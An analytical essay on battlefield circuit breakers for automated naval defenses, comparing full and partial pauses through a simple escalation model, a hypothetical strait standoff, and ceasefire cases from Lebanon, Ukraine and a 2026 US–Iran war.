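A pause in a crisis should break the loop in which each side's machines react to the other's, give people time to find out what has happened, make both sides less afraid of an attack, and show each side that the other wants to stop. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay that proposed a battlefield circuit breaker focuses on the first two purposes. It has less on the last two, perhaps because under a treaty the breaker would trip on every side at once, so nobody would have to guess why the other side had stopped.

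### How one shot leads to another

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how defenses that stay on can keep the loop going. Count every use of force as one engagement, including the interception of a drone, and suppose each engagement provokes *g* more on average. One shot then leads to *g* further engagements, those lead to *g*² more, and so on. If *g* is below one, the expected total, counting the first shot, is

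1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *g*)

At *g* = 0.3 the total is about 1.4, and at 0.9 it is ten. At one or above, the sum has no limit.

Suppose both groups in the strait switch to hold, but the rule against moving closer covers only ships and boats, so each admiral can still send drones to scout. After each shootdown, the side that lost a drone sends more to find out why, and the other side's guns shoot down 30 percent of those.

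| Drones sent after each shootdown | *g* | Expected total engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.2 | No limit |

A second drone adds about one engagement, but a third adds more than seven. So a partial pause can work at one level of activity and fail at a slightly higher one, even if the guns' settings stay the same.

Crews would struggle to notice that they were close to the limit. With three drones, about a third of first shootdowns provoke nothing, and a few long sequences raise the average to ten shootdowns per incident. Even with four drones, about 60 percent of incidents eventually die out. A navy could see several incidents end quietly and wrongly conclude that its settings were safe.

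The main thing that raises *g* is overlap between the areas the two sides defend. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the ranges of the two sides' defenses and *d* is the distance between the groups, the areas overlap when

*R*₁ + *R*₂ > *d*

Guns that reach two kilometers leave 26 kilometers of open water between the two groups' defended areas. Interceptors that reach 20 kilometers would make those areas overlap by ten kilometers, and a drone in the overlap could be patrolling its own side's area while intruding on the other's.

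*g* also rises if one side treats an interception as an attack, which is how the strait crisis began. During a hold, North's software could still make this mistake, but no boat could act on it. Long-range interceptors can cause a similar problem. If South fires one at a drone and misses, the interceptor may fly on toward North's ships at well over 200 meters a second. If North defines an incoming weapon as South does, its defenses will fire at the interceptor.

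A full stop reduces *g* to zero between machines, but people can still order a reply. If South shuts down with North's two missiles in the air, the deaths on South's ships may provoke more retaliation than intercepting the missiles would. A successful defense can leave less to avenge, as it did for Israel in April 2024, but it doesn't always prevent retaliation. In November 2026, US forces struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island after three attempted attacks on American installations in five days, even though defenders had intercepted all three, according to Global Times' *US strikes Iran's Qeshm Island after reported attack on Bahrain radar site*, which cites CBS News.

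In the model, all engagements are equal and *g* is constant. In a real crisis, each reply may be larger than the last, and leaders may decide to leave one unanswered.

### Time, fear and intent

Defenses that stay on provide time to resolve a crisis until their ammunition runs out. If South has 240 interceptors and uses two on each target, a dozen drones a day would exhaust them in ten days. A full stop provides more time if nobody attacks, but only a minute if missiles are already on their way.

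Requiring a person to approve each defensive shot uses up some of the time that the pause creates, because the officer who should be contacting the other navy has to watch a console instead. The fastest threats arrive before a person could approve a shot.

Fear of attack falls only if both sides keep the same functions running. In the salvo example, working defenses on both sides halved the damage from a surprise attack, but defenses on one side alone let that side attack without losing a ship.

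A partial pause is worst at conveying intent, because North can't see that the strike boats are on hold. A full halt conveys more, because a navy that turns off its radars gives up protection. Withdrawing the strike boats would reassure North more than either.

### Self-defense clauses in Lebanon

Governments often write a similar compromise into ceasefires, barring attacks but preserving the right of self-defense. One such ceasefire took effect between Israel and Lebanon on November 27, 2024. Its text, the United States and France's *Announcement of a Cessation of Hostilities and Related Commitments* (2024), required Lebanon to prevent Hezbollah, an Iran-backed armed group, from carrying out "any operations against Israel." Israel promised not to carry out "any offensive military operations against Lebanese targets," and both countries kept their right of self-defense under international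 law.

In effect, Hezbollah had to stop completely and Israel only partly. The agreement set up a US-chaired monitoring body, and Israel and Lebanon would report alleged violations to it. But it didn't define "offensive" or explain how close an attack had to be before self-defense could begin. Both sides were working from the same text, which the IDF, Israel's military, publishes on its website.

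Israel had 60 days to withdraw its troops. During that time UN peacekeepers expressed concern that Israeli forces were still destroying homes, farmland and roads, and Lebanese state media reported an air strike in the Baalbek region, far from the border (TRT World's *UNIFIL sounds alarm over Israeli 'destruction' in southern Lebanon*). Israel kept striking what it described as Hezbollah's efforts to rearm.

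The arrangement still halted the full-scale war of 2024 for about 15 months. The model's *g* stayed low largely because a badly weakened Hezbollah rarely fired back. That changed in early March 2026, when Hezbollah launched rockets after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Israel responded with repeated strikes, according to The Daily Aus' *Lebanon and Israel negotiate a 10-day ceasefire deal*.

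The next truce, in April 2026, had a wider exception. In the text published by the Lebanese newspaper L'Orient Today, Israel could defend itself "at any time, against planned, imminent, or ongoing attacks." A rocket in the air is an ongoing attack, and a crew loading a launcher may be an imminent one. But a planned attack could be months away, with only a written plan and rockets in a warehouse. Under the 2024 wording, it could at least be argued that self-defense didn't extend to striking the warehouse.

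The strikes continued. Lebanon's Health Ministry counted more than 3,400 deaths between March 2 and early June, which includes the weeks before the truce (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Lebanon's UN envoy says Israeli violations aim to 'derail the resurgence'*). Lebanon's UN envoy told the Security Council that calling the attacks self-defense didn't exempt Israel from the rules on proportionality.

The United States brokered another framework on June 26. On a Thursday in August, UN peacekeepers recorded 120 Israeli projectiles in 16 hours and detected no launches by Hezbollah (Arab News, *UN peacekeepers record worst Israeli escalation in Lebanon since June ceasefire deal*). The day before, an explosion had reportedly killed two Israeli soldiers in a building they were preparing to demolish.

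Israel's foreign ministry also alleged violations on September 7, accusing Hezbollah of repeated drone attacks, of storing weapons and of putting command centers in civilian areas, according to Naharnet's *Israel accuses Hezbollah of repeatedly violating ceasefire agreement* (2026). Shooting down the drones would count as defense under almost any rule. Bombing a weapons store would not count under a rule that limits defense to stopping incoming munitions, but the April wording arguably allows it.

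### A month without strikes on power plants

Russia and Ukraine tried a halt that covered only certain targets. After a call with President Trump on March 18, 2025, President Putin agreed to stop attacking energy infrastructure for 30 days, and Ukraine accepted the idea. The Kremlin later published a list of protected sites, including power plants, substations, refineries, pipelines and dams. Both sides could keep their air defenses on and continue attacking other targets.

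A list of sites is easier to apply than the word "offensive" because an inspector can see whether a missile hit a refinery, but no independent body carried out inspections. The two governments accused each other of violations almost daily, and each blamed the other for a fire at a gas metering station in Sudzha, in Russia's Kursk region.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said in April that Russia was hitting fewer energy sites but had turned to other civilian targets. On April 13 Russian missiles killed more than 30 people in the city of Sumy. After 30 days, the Kremlin said the halt had expired. Even a partial halt that both sides mostly keep may only redirect the attacks. A pause that stopped strike boats but not strike drones would carry the same risk.

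### The Iran war

The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire on April 7, 2026, after more than five weeks of war. A US official said the military had halted all offensive operations but would continue defensive ones, according to Business Standard's *US military halts all offensive operations against Iran* (2026). Iran's foreign minister said that if attacks on Iran stopped, its forces would "cease their defensive operations" (Michigan Public (2026)). Although the Americans said they would continue defensive operations and the Iranians said they would end theirs, both apparently meant that they would stop attacking each other.

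The halt lasted several weeks. Erickson (2026), in *For War Powers Resolution purposes, US hostilities with Iran*, quotes a senior official on April 30 as saying that the two countries had not exchanged fire since April 7. The official had a legal reason to say so, because the War Powers Resolution gives a president 60 days to end hostilities that Congress hasn't authorized.

Violence resumed in early May, when the United States began helping stranded ships leave the Strait of Hormuz, with US and Iranian forces in the same narrow waters. US forces destroyed six Iranian boats on May 4, according to Marine Link, or nine, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio: Project Freedom is a ‘defensive operation’*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the next day that a defensive operation meant "no shooting unless we're shot at first," Time (2026) reported.

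Rubio's rule sets when US forces may respond, but it doesn't limit the response. On May 7 Iranian forces attacked three American destroyers with missiles, drones and small boats. CENTCOM (2026), the US military command for the Middle East, announced that its forces had intercepted the incoming weapons and carried out "self-defense strikes" on launch sites, command posts and surveillance sites. The hold column would have allowed only the interceptions.

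But the exchange didn't end the ceasefire. President Trump called the strikes "just a love tap" and said the ceasefire was still in effect, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Strikes Iran in Response to Attacks as Ceasefire Tested*. Leaders can reduce *g* by deciding to treat an exchange as minor, but an autonomous boat can do this only if its engineers have specified which exchanges it should ignore.

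On May 25 American forces hit missile sites and boats that were trying to lay mines, again calling the strikes self-defense (Washington Examiner's *US launches ‘self-defense strikes’ in Iran as peace negotiations continue* (2026)). Iran made a similar claim in June. After exchanging fire with Israel, its military announced a halt to "offensive operations" but threatened a harsher response to further attacks, including any in southern Lebanon, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran's military says it is halting offensive operations against Israel* (2026). A strike that Israel considered self-defense under one ceasefire could therefore break another. Lebanon treated the two ceasefires as separate, and in August an official source said Beirut cared only about what it had negotiated with Israel directly, according to Arab News' *Lebanon says end of US-Iran truce does not affect Beirut’s agreements*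 (2026).

A new US–Iranian understanding in June also broke down, and the next few days show a loop running at human speed:

- On June 25 an Iranian drone hit a merchant ship. The next day US aircraft struck missile and drone stores and coastal radars, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Strikes Iran in Response to Attack on Commercial Vessel* (2026).
- Iran then attacked American military targets in the region, by the account of its state broadcaster in Press TV's *US CENTCOM reports renewing aggression against Iran* (2026).
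- On June 27 a drone hit a tanker, and the Americans struck again. This time their targets included air defense sites and communication systems (CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Conduct Additional Strikes After Iran’s Latest Commercial Ship Attack* (2026)).
- By June 29 both sides had agreed to back off. A senior US official told Axios that they had decided to stop "all kinetic activity", according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. It traced the clash to conflicting interpretations of the terms on the strait.

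The halt to all kinetic activity lasted less than two weeks. On July 11 the United States began striking Iran again after what Iran called a warning shot hit a civilian vessel (Associated Press' *US military says it is striking Iran in response to attack* (2026)). The April halt, which explicitly kept defensive operations going, had lasted about twice as long.

The best evidence that a full stop calms a crisis came later that month. Axios' *Trump ordered military not to conduct strikes in Iran Friday* (2026) reports that after 13 days of daily strikes, Trump ordered the military not to carry out new ones on July 24. Two nights later, Iran said it had stopped too, because the Americans had, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says halts Middle East attacks as US holds fire* (2026). Neither side had to classify anything, since Iran could see that no bombs had fallen. But both sides may have had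 other reasons to stop. Axios also reported a view that strikes at that level were achieving little more, and Al-Monitor mentioned concern about dwindling munitions.

By early December the fighting around Hormuz had reached its highest level since the summer. US forces were intercepting about a dozen Iranian drones a day and had hit several air defense installations, according to The Times of Israel's *US-Iran fighting around Hormuz heating up significantly*, citing the New York Times. Iran had also shot down several American drones. A partial pause is supposed to leave air defenses in place, but in this fighting they were targets.

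People ordered most of these strikes, so the war is poor evidence about machine speed. It is better evidence that a halt's wording matters less than whether the two sides have settled their dispute and can keep their forces apart.

### Why some would stop everything

A full pause allows no exceptions, so any shot is a violation, and a sailor with binoculars can identify a violation. Under a partial pause, someone has to decide whether each shot was defensive, and the side that fired it decides first. The exception for defensive fire can also widen. In Lebanon, it grew in less than 18 months from self-defense under international law to action against planned attacks.

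Turning off defenses as well prevents good-faith mistakes. If the Iranian air-defense missiles that hit Flight 752 had been switched off, the 176 people aboard would have lived. If both navies turn off their defenses, neither has to worry that the other is preparing to attack while protected from retaliation.

### Why commanders would refuse

An admiral who accepts a full stop risks every life in the group if the opponent cheats or a missile is already in the air. Few would take that risk, and an admiral who expected such an order could find ways around it. The navy might set the breaker's threshold so high that it never trips. It might leave the guns on and deny it, so an opponent who expected them to be silent would meet gunfire. Or it might fire first as the escalation metric neared the threshold. Each of these is worse than a partial pause with agreed limits.

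A partial pause could calm more crises than a full halt, even if it is less effective when used, because navies might accept it more often. As an invented example, suppose a full halt would calm 80 percent of the crises in which both navies used it, and a partial pause 50 percent. If both navies would accept a full halt in 20 percent of crises and a partial pause in 60 percent, the full halt would calm 16 percent of all crises and the partial pause 30 percent. With the partial pause's figures unchanged, the full halt would calm more crises only if both navies accepted it in more than 37.5 percent of them.

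The distance between the forces largely determines which argument is stronger. At 30 kilometers the commanders are right, and a full stop would invite the attack it was meant to prevent. If both sides' strike boats have withdrawn beyond missile range, each navy gets most of an hour's warning and can switch off much more. So the two navies could start with a partial pause, move the boats apart, and only then stop most of what is left.

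### Trading within limits

American stock exchanges also use a measure between normal trading and a halt. Since 2013, they have kept each share's price within a band around its recent average, 5 percent either way for most large companies during the main part of the day. Trading continues inside the band. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

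South could treat its guns similarly. They would fire automatically at incoming missiles within two kilometers of a ship. If they fired at more than three targets in ten minutes, both admirals would get an alert and have to talk. An exchange can reject an order outside the band without endangering anyone, but the alert shouldn't switch the guns off, because another missile may be coming.

Price bands have had problems too. On August 24, 2015, they triggered nearly 1,300 trading halts, many of them in funds whose prices depended on shares that were also halted. If a missile attack tripped the limit on all ten of South's ships at once, the admirals would get ten alerts about the same event.

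### Four options compared

The table compares four defaults for two groups within missile range of each other. In all four, strikes stop when the pause begins, but under automatic re-arming they resume if a ship is hit.

| Default | Breaks the loop? | Buys time? | Lowers fear of attack? | Signals intent? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | Yes between machines, though people may retaliate for losses | Only if nobody attacks | No, because each side is exposed | Fairly well, since any shot is a violation | A missile already in the air, or an opponent who cheats |
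| Defense on human approval | Mostly, if the people approving shots are careful | Some, but officers spend part of it on approvals | A little, since approval is too slow for fast missiles | Weakly | An operator who is late, absent or out of contact |
| Automatic point defense within a fixed perimeter | Yes, while the defended areas stay apart and few drones come close | Yes, until the ammunition runs out | Yes, if both sides keep similar defenses on | Weakly, unless the strike boats also withdraw | Shooting down an airliner or a friendly aircraft |
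| Automatic re-arming | No, because one false trigger restores strikes | Very little | Possibly, if it deters the opponent, but it adds fear of an accident | Poorly, because it looks like a threat | A war that starts by mistake |
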